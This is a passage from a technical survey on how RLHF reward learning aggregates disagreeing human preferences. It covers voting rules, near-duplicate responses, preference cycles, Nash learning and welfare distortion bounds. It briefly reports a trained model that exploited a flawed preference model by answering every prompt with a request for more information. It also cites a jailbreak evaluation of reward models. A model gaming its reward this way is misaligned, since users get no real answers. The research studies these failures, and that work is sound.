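They also tested the theory on a synthetic problem whose alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Each number below 0.8 was worth its own value, and each number from 0.8 up was equally likely to be worth twice its value or nothing. Average utility therefore rose steadily from 0 to 1, but the Borda score dropped at 0.8, from about 0.9 to 0.45, because half the time the alternatives above that point were worth nothing and lost most of their comparisons. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

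A second experiment used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
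|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In the combined model, helpfulness sometimes outweighed harm. This agrees with the Borda account, though other ways of averaging the two criteria could produce a similar result. The researchers also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each response. A wide range indicates that annotators disagreed, even when nobody recorded why. In one version, ranking responses by the low end of the range instead of the mean cut the jailbreak figure from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness.

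### Scores depend on the other responses

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with, as in the previous section's example of uneven sampling. If both responses in each pair come from the same distribution, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against that distribution. In RLHF, that distribution is often a particular language model's output.

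If some responses are compared against weaker opponents than others, the fitted rewards still reproduce each response's overall win rate. But they no longer rank responses by win rate, because a response needs a higher reward to win half its comparisons against strong opponents than against weak ones.

Near-duplicates can change the result even when annotators compare every pair equally often. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example with three groups of annotators. Response a beats b by 64% to 36%, b beats c by the same margin, and c beats a by 55% to 45%. They then add an exact copy of c.

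| Response | Borda score | Borda score after copying c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 54.5% | 51.3% |
| b | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| c | 45.5% | 47.0% |

The copy adds another easy win for b and another narrow loss for a, so the highest reward moves from a to b even though nobody's preferences have changed. In the example, a has the highest average utility, so the switch to b loses about 9% of welfare.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues therefore weight each comparison by how distinctive its two responses are. They represent responses as points in a space, and a response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. If the space is a square and the data contain responses at three of its corners, their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a response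 close to the third changes the first two weights only to 34% and 24%, and the two near-duplicates share the remaining 42%. The researchers prove that if annotators' utilities change gradually with distance, the effect of adding a duplicate on the weighted rewards can be made as small as desired by placing the duplicate close enough to the original.

They tried this on descriptions of Paris, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both to write the descriptions and to play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard loss, but barely moved the averages under the weighted loss. They built this example to show the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how common it is. The weighted loss also depends on a good measure of distance. If the measure places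 a claim close to its negation, for example, the two will share a weight even though annotators may feel very differently about them.

### Majority labels change the rule

Developers sometimes collect several opinions on the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. Every win rate becomes 1 or 0, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of its comparisons that it wins by majority.

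This can change which response has the highest reward. The first section had a profile in which 51 people rank a, b, c and 49 rank b, c, a. A reward fitted to the win rates puts b first, while one fitted to majority labels puts a first. Either can be the better choice:

- If the 51 value a at 1 and b at 0.9, and the 49 value only b, also at 1, then b has average utility 0.95 and a has 0.51.
- If the 51 value a at 1 and b at 0.1, and the 49 value b at 0.5, c at 0.4 and a at 0, then a has 0.51, b has 0.30 and c has 0.20.

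In the second case, the majority is right about every pair, but the reward fitted to the win rates still puts the wrong response first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen. Alipour and Goyal's upper bounds on distortion are the same for Borda and Copeland, so they give no reason to prefer either way of labelling.

A step that looks like data cleaning can therefore be a choice of voting rule. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use voting theory to make such choices deliberately. Their position paper asks who should give feedback, in what form, and how developers should combine it. To show that the last question matters, they give a profile of 23 voters on which three well-known rules elect different alternatives. Borda elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly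 eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which here resolves a majority cycle by dropping its narrowest win, elects B. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig also argued in 2024 for using social choice to study RLHF.

### How a unanimous choice can lose

The Borda result requires that each response's score can be set independently of the others. In practice, many responses appear in only one comparison, and the reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen. Developers therefore fit a function of a response's features, so the scores of different responses cannot be set separately.

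In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the case where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. This is like freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top. With two features, each response is a point in the plane and the weights form an arrow θ. The reward measures how far the point lies in the direction of the arrow.

Their example starts with response a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Two thirds of annotators have the arrow (1, 1), so they rank a, b, c. The other third have the arrow (−1, 0) and rank c, b, a. Annotators always choose the response they rank higher, so a beats b, b beats c and a beats c in two thirds of their comparisons. The best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the three scores evenly. Only a horizontal arrow does this, because a and b are at the same height and c is not. The fitted arrow is (0.47,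 0), directly opposite the minority's.

We now add a response d at (−0.01, 0.02), very close to c. Both groups value d 0.01 more than c, so every annotator prefers d to c. We also add near-copies of a and b to keep the other comparisons in balance. The fitted arrow moves only slightly, to about (0.45, 0.02), and gives d a reward about 0.004 lower than c's.

Any arrow between those of the two groups would have ranked d above c, because it would be a positive mixture of utilities that are all higher for d than for c. The fitted arrow lies outside that range. The majority's arrow would also have ranked every pair as the majority does, so the fitted reward violates majority rule as well as unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures can occur for a broad class of convex loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

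*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to the arrow's limited length. When annotators disagree, a long arrow makes overconfident predictions, so the loss limits how long it can be. Responses a and c are far apart, so turning the arrow changes the predictions for that pair a lot. It hardly changes the prediction for c and d, even though the annotators are unanimous about them. The fit therefore sets the arrow's direction mainly to suit the pairs that are far apart. A fixed limit on the arrow's length can produce the same failure with only one annotator.

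The problem persists with more flexible reward functions. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree k, using an example with k(k + 1) + 2 responses (112 for degree 10). They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the parameters. A sufficiently flexible function could avoid the failure by giving each of these responses its own score, but unanimity could fail again for that function with a larger set of responses.

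The linear and polynomial examples depend on two almost identical responses. Ranking them in the wrong order reduces welfare very little, so the proofs don't show that reward models often reject clear improvements. Unanimity is also rare among large numbers of people. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and one response is better on all of them.

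Several remedies exist for linear rewards. Ge and colleagues design a version of Copeland that respects every unanimous preference. They also prove that a linear rule can't do this if it uses only the majority winner of each pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that, on synthetic and real data, violates unanimity and majority rule less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. If comparisons are spread evenly across all directions and have the same length, a linear reward respects unanimity under some further assumptions, though it may still violate majority rule.

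### When reward learning respects majorities

These failures all involve disagreement or a restricted reward function. Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree, and the Borda result helps explain why. When annotators agree completely, comparisons reveal their shared utilities, as discussed in the previous section.

A small group of dissenters can't change the Borda ranking much. Suppose 95% of annotators share one set of utilities and the other 5% may have any preferences. A response's Borda score is 95% of its score within the large group plus 5% of its score among the dissenters. The dissenters can reverse the order of two responses only if the large group's scores for them differ by at most 0.05/0.95, or 5.3 percentage points.

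Reward learning can also work when people disagree more widely, as long as they disagree about every response in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if individual deviations from a response's average utility are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each, then under a mild further condition the fitted reward ranks responses by average utility. The win rate of x against y then depends only on the difference between their average utilities, and it is above one half exactly when x has the higher average. Borda, majority rule and average utility therefore rank responses the same way. The Pell Grant example violates the same-distribution condition, because people disagree far more about information on grants than about the alternatives.

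Another defence is that RLHF respects majorities and Condorcet winners when developers have a single annotator judge each pair, a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) cite in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. With one label per pair, every win rate is 1 or 0, as it is with majority labels, so a reward with free scores follows the Copeland rule. If the labels form a consistent order, the fitted reward reproduces it.

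But each of these majorities consists of a single annotator. If the population splits 51 to 49 on a pair, a randomly chosen annotator will give the minority's answer 49% of the time. The guarantee therefore applies to the population's preferences only if a single annotator usually agrees with the majority.

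## What happens to reward learning when preferences form cycles?

A majority cycle leaves no response that beats all the others, but a reward model must still give one of them the highest score. Suppose annotators compare three responses to a prompt. Response a beats b by 90 to 10, b beats c by 60 to 40, and c beats a by 60 to 40. These numbers could come from real disagreement, annotators who contradict themselves, or bad luck in sampling, and the best way to handle them depends partly on the cause.

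### Where cycles come from

People who each have a consistent order of preference can still produce a cycle by disagreeing, as the first section showed, but there is a limit to how strong the cycle can be. Nobody with a consistent order prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, so each person agrees with at most two of the three majorities, and the three win rates add up to at most 200%. The first section's cycle reaches this limit, with win rates of 65%, 75% and 60%. The same limit applies to people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, because their win rates match those of randomly drawn rankings.

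In the new example the win rates add up to 210%, so disagreement alone cannot explain them. If the figures are exact, at least 10% of the people must choose in a circle themselves. One population that fits is:

| People | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, b, c |
| 40 | c, a, b |
| 10 | b, c, a |
| 10 | a over b, b over c, but c over a |

Someone can end up in the last group by weighing several criteria. Suppose an annotator ranks the responses a, b, c for accuracy, b, c, a for clarity and c, a, b for brevity, and always chooses the response that is better on two of the three criteria. They then prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

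Sampling error can also create a cycle where none exists. If a coin toss decided each of the three comparisons among three responses, the results would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Even an annotator with consistent utilities gives cyclic answers 21% of the time if β = 5 and the three responses are spaced 0.1 apart in utility.

The clearest way to separate these causes is to ask the same people about all three pairs more than once. If each person's answers are consistent but the totals form a cycle, the people disagree. If one person's answers form a cycle that disappears when the questions are repeated, the cause is noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, noise produces cycles in both directions equally often, so a clear excess in one direction suggests that the preferences themselves are intransitive.

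With pooled data, a developer can only check whether the total exceeds 200%, and this takes many answers. If 100 different people judge each pair, the total has a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, so 210% is not clearly above the limit. About 230 answers per pair would put that total two standard errors above the limit.

### How often cycles occur

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI judges' preferences form cycles. The researchers used AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which one language model compares the responses of others, and tested four sets of three models. They showed the judge each pair of responses twice in each order and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's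 formed cycles on 21% to 23% of prompts in every set, close to the 25% expected from random choices.

Part of the problem was position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. Averaging also removed most of the cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 models over the whole benchmark, the overall win rates contained no cycle. Both judges are now old, and the difference between them suggests that stronger judges are more consistent.

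Cycles are easier to find when several criteria are treated as voters. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does this with metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, with language models as the candidates. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, some set of three metrics produced a cycle among some set of three models. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) trained five reward models on human ratings, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Using these models as voters on 20 responses to each prompt, they found a cycle for 57% of prompts. Both figures include every subject or prompt with at least one cycle. Twenty responses contain 1,140 sets of three, so a prompt can have a cycle even if nearly all of its comparisons are consistent.

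None of these figures measures how often a single person's comparisons of model responses form cycles. Pásztor and colleagues cite work by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani as evidence that people make intransitive choices. But a dataset in which each annotator compares one pair per prompt can't show whether any annotator's preferences are intransitive.

### What a single reward leaves out

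No reward function can match all three majority preferences in the example. If r(a) > r(b) and r(b) > r(c), then r(a) > r(c), but most people prefer c to a.

Because the standard fit ranks responses by Borda score, it puts a first with 65%, c second with 50% and b last with 35%. Only one of the three majorities agrees with this order. The fitted rewards are 0.42 for a, 0 for c and −0.42 for b, up to a constant. They predict that a beats c and c beats b, each by 60 to 40, but the data show the opposite in both cases. With a reference policy that produces the three responses equally often and a KL penalty of τ = 0.05, more than 99.9% of the RLHF-trained model's responses are a.

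To see what the reward misses, we can split the data into two parts. Let the margin of x over y be x's win rate minus y's. Give each response a score equal to its average margin against all three responses, counting a tie with itself. The scores are 0.2 for a, −0.2 for b and 0 for c. Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves the same amount for every pair:

| Pair | Margin | Difference in scores | Circular part |
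|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| b over c | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| c over a | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The circular part raises each response's win rate against one rival and lowers it equally against the other, so it cancels out of every Borda score. The fitted reward would be the same if there were no cycle and a beat b 70 to 30, a beat c 60 to 40, and c beat b 60 to 40. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, use this kind of split to compare methods of training on preferences, and credit a more refined version to Jiang and colleagues (2011).

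The cancellation requires annotators to compare every pair equally often. If nobody compares a with c, the fitted order is a, b, c. If nobody compares a with b, the order is b, c, a, and if nobody compares b with c, the order is c, a, b. Which response comes first therefore depends on which comparison is missing.

### Are cycles inevitable?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when there are no ties, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no majority cycle. Even without a cycle, the reward a developer fits may disagree with some majorities, because Borda can miss a Condorcet winner.

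They also ask how likely cycles are when each annotator independently draws a ranking at random. Some rankings may be more likely than others, within fixed limits. With three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The number of responses must grow, not the number of annotators, although Dong and colleagues describe the result the other way round.

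This result is weaker than it may seem. If all rankings are equally likely, any set of three responses forms a cycle only 5.6% of the time with three annotators, and 8.8% of the time with a very large number. Cycles become almost certain as responses are added because the number of sets of three grows so quickly. The limits on the weights also prevent any one ranking from keeping majority support as the number of responses grows. If more than half of the annotators shared a ranking, the majority preference between any two responses would match it, so there would be no cycle.

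Cycles among poor responses also matter little if one response, called a Condorcet winner, beats every other. Liu and colleagues show that under their assumptions a Condorcet winner becomes rare too, but more slowly. With m responses, the probability that one exists falls like 1/√m for three annotators and close to 1/m for a large odd number of annotators, ignoring logarithmic factors. But real alternatives often differ in quality in ways that most judges recognize, as the absence of cycles among 20 models in AlpacaEval illustrates.

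Whether a cycle appears in a reward model's data also depends on the model's features. If the features don't distinguish a from c, the model must give both the same reward, and the cycle is absent from the comparisons as the model represents them. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, its loss beyond that of a predictor that knows every win rate, into two terms. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. The agreement cost comes from comparisons that no single reward function can fit, even when the features distinguish the responses.

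In the running example, a model that can't distinguish a from c has an excess loss of 0.106 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. A model that distinguishes all three alternatives has an excess loss of 0.095, all of it agreement cost, so richer features reduce the total only slightly.

Dong and colleagues found the same pattern with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As they increased the number of features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. But extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a reward model can ignore them. Any rise in the total must therefore come from how the reward is fitted, for example from limited training or restrictions on the reward. Agreement cost can also arise without a majority cycle. The previous section's example with a compromise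 response has no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry reward fits all of its win rates exactly.

### Nash learning

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains a policy without reducing the comparisons to a single reward. It has two steps:

1. Train a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the first response's win rate against the second. Because its prediction depends on the pair, it can represent a cycle.
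2. Train a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival.

In the second step, two policies each produce a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. The game is symmetric, so a policy ties with a copy of itself, and an equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any rival.

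For a single prompt without a KL limit, the equilibrium policy is a maximal lottery. For a cycle of three, the first section's rule gives a probability of 1/6 to a, 1/6 to b and 2/3 to c. This policy ties, on average, with every rival. The RLHF policy, which almost always produces a, loses 60 to 40 to a rival that always produces c.

In practice, developers subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff. The equilibrium is then unique, and it satisfies

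π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(P(y, π)/τ)

where P(y, π) is y's average win rate against the policy π itself. This is the RLHF formula with a win rate in place of the reward. A response's reward is fixed before training the policy, but its win rate against π changes as π does. With equal reference probabilities and τ = 0.05, the equilibrium gives a 30.4%, b 11.2% and c 58.4%.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a KL limit or ties, the Nash policy randomizes exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, which requires a preference cycle. It then mixes at least three responses. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but the size of the minority doesn't determine whether the policy mixes. If 51% of people prefer a to every other response, the policy always produces a, and the other 49% have no influence.

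### Approaching the equilibrium by self-play

With three responses, a linear program can compute the equilibrium. A language model has far too many possible responses for that, so developers use self-play, in which the policy competes against its own recent versions. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, describe a standard update. For two players and no KL penalty, the new policy is

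πₜ₊₁(y) proportional to πₜ(y) × e^(η P(y, πₜ))

where η sets the step size. Responses that do well against the current policy become more likely.

Suppose the policy starts by producing the three responses equally often. Their win rates against it are 60% for a, 50% for c and 40% for b, so a becomes more common and b less common. This helps c, because c beats a. With small steps, a and c have equal win rates of about 53% once the policy produces a about 47% of the time, b 17% and c 36%. After that, c has the highest win rate, which eventually helps b, which in turn helps a.

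The current policy therefore keeps circling, but its average over time approaches the equilibrium. Wu and colleagues cite a guarantee that after T rounds the average policy has an error of at most order 1/√T. They measure the error by the duality gap, the best rival's win rate against the policy minus the policy's win rate against that rival. For a policy that always produces a, the gap is 20 percentage points.

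Using the average policy would mean keeping every past version of the model. With later methods, the final policy itself provably converges. Koriyama and Liang show this for the game with a KL penalty. With a suitable step size, convergence is fast, especially when the circular part of the preferences is small. They also find that in that case, the first round of self-play closely matches RLHF with a reward based on average preferences, and the circular part first has an effect in the second round. Later rounds change little, so two rounds may be enough.

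### Other games

A Nash policy must choose its response without seeing its opponent's. Pásztor and colleagues let the players move in turn, as in a Stackelberg game. A leader responds first, and a follower sees that response and tries to give one that people prefer. In the example, the follower's best reply to a is c, to b is a, and to c is b. The leader wins 40% of comparisons if it starts with a or c, but only 10% if it starts with b. It can therefore always choose a, or always choose c, without randomizing.

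If a user dislikes the first answer and asks for another, the follower's replies move through the cycle. Pásztor and colleagues give an example in which a third of users rank three responses a > b > c, a third b > c > a, and a third c > a > b. Three draws from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite 70% of the time, while the leader's answer and the follower's two replies always include it.

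They train one model for both roles, asking it for an answer and then for an improvement on that answer. In tests on a small language model, the leader's answers tied with a Nash-trained model's, and the follower's improved answers beat the Nash-trained model's in 59% of comparisons. Both models beat one trained with RLHF. But the follower had the advantage of a second attempt, and the responses were judged by the same preference model that supplied the training signal. That preference model counts the attributes on which a response is better, whereas the RLHF model was trained to maximize the average reward, so its losses may not be due to cycles.

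Training a larger model in both roles raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 8.8% to 35.0% as the leader and 44.6% as the follower. But the follower's accuracy on a separate test of following precise instructions fell from 67.5% to 61.9%.

Koriyama and Liang find Nash learning too pessimistic, because it prepares for the worst possible opponent. They propose repeatedly replacing the current answer x with a new one y, drawn with probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) measures how much people prefer y to x. How often each answer appears in the long run determines the policy. With U set to the log-odds of the win rate and equal reference probabilities, the example gives:

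| Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, τ = 0.05 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| RLHF, τ = 1 | 47.8% | 20.7% | 31.5% |
| Markov chain | 41.7% | 21.3% | 37.0% |
| Nash learning, τ = 0.05 | 30.4% | 11.2% | 58.4% |
| Nash learning, no KL limit | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The Markov chain uses the whole cycle but still favours a, whose large win over b makes it the usual replacement for b.

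Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, address the problem of the 51% majority by letting the model produce k responses and the user choose one. The extra responses don't help if a Nash policy always produces the same one, so they use a game with k + 1 players. Its equilibrium policy is a stable k-lottery, as described earlier for metric distortion. Against any rival policy that produces a single response, a user finds at least one of the k responses as good as the rival's with probability at least k/(k + 1), or 75% for three responses. No method can guarantee a higher probability.

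Wu and colleagues also use more than two players, but reward each for its average win rate against the others. Cai and Zheng point out that the ordinary Nash policy is an equilibrium of that game too, so adding players doesn't improve the guarantee. Wu and colleagues report better benchmark results than two-player methods, and training against more varied opponents may be the reason.

### Should a model preserve the cycle?

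A Nash policy can give different answers to two people who ask the same question. In the example, one user in six gets b, although 90% of people prefer a to b. This randomization does little harm when the responses differ only in style, but it is harder to defend for medical or legal advice, where consistency matters. Randomization is unnecessary when there is a Condorcet winner, which is more likely when a question has a clearly correct answer.

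Nash probabilities also do not measure popularity, because improving a response can make the policy produce it less often. If all three majorities were 60 to 40, the lottery would give each response a probability of one third. If a's majority over b then grew to 90 to 10, a's probability would fall to one sixth. This happens because b, the only response that beats c, becomes much riskier to choose, so c gains probability.

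Exact duplicates affect maximal lotteries less than they affect reward learning. In the previous section, copying c moved the highest reward from a to b. The maximal lottery for that example gives a 42%, b 15% and c 42%, and a copy of c only shares c's 42%. Halpern and colleagues note that even very close near-duplicates can still change the lottery. Suppose a beats b by 50.1 to 49.9, and a slightly reworded version of b beats both by the same margin. Without a KL limit, adding the new version switches the Nash policy from always producing a to always producing the new version. A KL penalty makes the change gradual.

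Nash learning also needs more comparisons. A reward model can rank 20 responses with 20 scores, while a preference model needs 190 predictions to compare every pair. Self-play avoids comparing them all, but it must keep generating responses as the opponent changes. Pásztor and colleagues say their method, which uses two samples per prompt, needs about as much computation as other online methods. They note that some Nash methods also require sampling from a mixture of two policies, which takes a lot of computation.

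A preference model that can represent cycles can still be wrong. In one of Pásztor and colleagues' training runs, the preference model rewarded brevity and simplicity, so the trained model answered every prompt with a short request for more information.

If a cycle comes from noise or an inconsistent judge, there is little reason to preserve it. *ELSPR* (2025) treats an AI judge's circular choices as faulty training data and filters them out, after earlier attempts to prevent them by changing the prompt did little. Xu and colleagues compared every pair of models, instead of comparing each with one baseline, and fitted a single Bradley–Terry score to each model. This raised the ranking's correlation with human votes on the Chatbot Arena website from 95.0% to 96.4%, so discarding the circular part of the preferences did no apparent harm in that case.

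When consistent people disagree, the cycle is real, and anyone who wants to follow majorities has good reason not to ignore one of them arbitrarily. Halpern and colleagues regard the lottery as a record of unresolved disagreement. But average utilities always put responses in a consistent order, so someone who wants to maximize average utility would see the cycle as a sign of missing information about how much people care. In the example, the best response may be a or c, depending on whether the 40 people who rank a first or the 40 who rank c first care most. Neither the fitted reward nor the lottery can supply that information.

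## How much average welfare do RLHF and Nash learning guarantee?

Comparisons may not be enough to identify the response with the highest average utility, but the welfare a training method can lose is bounded. If the trained model can move any distance from the reference policy, the bounds for voting rules apply directly. RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner, so its distortion is at most 2D(β). Nash learning produces a maximal lottery, whose distortion is at most D(β). At β = 10, these bounds are 10 and 5.

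In practice, developers limit the trained model's KL divergence from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning keeps its guarantee under this limit, while RLHF can lose almost all of the available welfare.

### The best policy within reach

Take a single prompt and a KL limit K. A policy π is allowed if KL(π, π_ref) ≤ K, and W(π) is the expected welfare of the response it produces. The distortion of a training method is the largest possible value of

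(highest W(π) of any allowed π) / (W of the policy that the method returns)

over all populations, reference policies and limits, given unlimited comparisons. Treating each prompt separately assumes that the model can adjust its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others.

An example with β = 10 shows why the benchmark has to be the best allowed policy:

| Share of people | Utility for a | Utility for b | Utility for c |
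|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.1000 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

The reference policy produces a and b about equally often and almost never produces c. The KL limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is enough to move nearly all the probability to a or to b. But making a very rare response common requires a large KL divergence, so if c is rare enough, no allowed policy can produce it often. The best allowed policy therefore produces a nearly all the time and has welfare of about 0.1.

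If the benchmark were c, the best response overall, even a developer who knew everyone's utilities would appear to lose nine tenths of the welfare. A worse reference policy could make the ratio arbitrarily large for every method, so the ratio would measure the quality of the reference policy rather than that of the training.

Another possibility is to compare the trained policy with the best policy that is no farther from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues reject this because a method that always returns the reference policy would get a perfect score. Its KL divergence is zero, so it would be compared only with itself. In the example, the reference policy would have a distortion of 1 even though its welfare is 0.05, half of what the limit allows.

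### How RLHF chooses the wrong response

Now suppose that c is far more common in the comparison data than a or b, so annotators who see a or b nearly always see it next to c. The table shows how often a and b win and which people account for those wins.

| Comparison | From the 0.02% | From the 99.98% | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over c | 0.0100% | 0.0123% | 0.0223% |
| b over c | 0.0200% | 0.0045% | 0.0245% |
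| a over b | almost 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often. The fitted reward depends on these rare wins, and relative to c it is about −8.31 for b and −8.41 for a. RLHF can't move much probability to c, so it puts nearly all the probability on b, which has a higher reward than a. The resulting policy's welfare is 0.0002, about 1/500 of what the best allowed policy achieves. Training has also reduced welfare to about 1/250 of the reference policy's.

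Like the factor D(β), this loss comes from the sigmoid, but here the cause is its flat tail. The majority much prefers c to both a and b, so although a gives them 0.1 more utility than b, their chance of choosing a over c is only 0.0123%, compared with 0.0045% for b. The small group is indifferent between a and c but prefers b to c, so it chooses a over c 50% of the time and b over c nearly 100% of the time. Although the group is tiny, this larger difference outweighs the majority's. A direct comparison of a with b would fall on the steep part of the curve and show the majority's preference clearly, but the data contain hardly any such comparisons.

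For the general result, Gölz and colleagues set the majority's utility for a to 1/β and make the minority's size proportional to e^(−β). The welfare of a is then about 1/β and that of b is proportional to e^(−β), so RLHF's distortion grows at least exponentially in β. The same bound applies to DPO because, when the scores are unconstrained, it reaches the same policy as RLHF with a matching KL penalty.

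Without the KL limit, maximizing the reward would select c, which also has the highest average utility in this population. The upper bound for Borda holds because the Borda winner wins at least half of its comparisons. Under a KL limit, the only available responses may be ones that lose almost all of their comparisons, and the bound then doesn't determine which of them the reward will favour.

### How extreme is the example?

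In the comparison data, c has to be at least 21,000 times as common as a or b. Otherwise, the few direct comparisons between a and b are enough for a to get the higher reward. Gölz and colleagues point out that c can stand for many equally good responses, each as common as a or b, so no single response has to appear that often.

The reference policy also has to produce c far less often than "almost never" suggests. The fitted reward for c is more than 8 points above the rewards for a and b, while those two differ by less than 0.1. If c has any realistic probability, RLHF uses the KL limit mainly to produce more of it, which is good for welfare. The table gives the outcome for several reference probabilities of c, when nearly all comparisons are against c:

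| Reference probability of c | Welfare under RLHF | Best allowed welfare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.112 | 0.128 | 1.14 |
| 10^(−100) | 0.0088 | 0.100 | 11 |
| 10^(−400) | 0.0002 | 0.100 | 490 |
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.100 | 500 |

The reference policy must be effectively unable to produce the kind of response that dominates the comparisons. This might happen if a developer trained a weak model on comparisons between a much stronger model's answers.

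The size of the loss also depends on β. At β = 10, people choose a response worth 0 to them over one worth 1 only once in 22,000 comparisons. At β = 4.6, they do so 1% of the time, and the same construction gives a ratio of about 6.4. Changing the majority's utility for a can raise this to nearly 11, which is still much worse than Nash learning's 2.34 but far below 500.

Finally, the result assumes unlimited data. At β = 10, a developer would need tens of billions of comparisons to tell a win rate of 0.0245% from one of 0.0223%, because a and b appear so rarely. With less data, which of them got the higher reward would depend on chance. A real reward model would also score a and b partly by their resemblance to other responses, whereas the analysis sets each response's score independently.

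### When comparisons come from the reference policy

If the two responses in each comparison came from the reference policy, annotators would mostly compare a with b. Response a would win 73% of the time and get the higher reward, and RLHF would move towards it. The exponential bound therefore depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model can produce.

Gölz and colleagues didn't find an upper bound on RLHF's distortion when the reference policy matches the sampling distribution, and they called the question pressing. They did show that distortion can still be close to β for large β. Their example of Borda's loss under uneven sampling still applies, because the reference policy may be just as uneven as the sampling and the KL limit may be too loose to matter.

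An upper bound is hard to prove because the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter once there is a limit on how far the policy can move, whereas only the response with the highest reward matters without one. The same limit might allow a small increase in the probability of an excellent but rare response or a large increase in that of a decent, common one, and the gaps determine which gives the higher average reward. Shrinking all the gaps by the same factor would do no harm under a fixed limit, since the same policy would still have the highest average reward. The fit can do harm because it can shrink some gaps much more than others.

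*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* cites later work on this question, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper called *Distortion of AI alignment revisited: RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner*. That title suggests a more favourable answer. But the exponential example is a proof, so a better guarantee must either add an assumption that excludes that example or measure the loss differently.

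### Losses without any bound

The results so far assume that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the choice of one response may depend on the other, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, whatever the value of β. The proof by Gölz and colleagues doesn't need a KL limit.

They build a chain of alternatives for three groups of equal size. To get from one alternative to the next, they take all the utility from the group that has the most and give each of the other two groups slightly less than half of it. Two groups then prefer the new alternative and one strongly prefers the old one. The amounts are chosen so that the new alternative narrowly wins, even though average utility has fallen. At β = 5, the chain begins as follows:

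| Alternative | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
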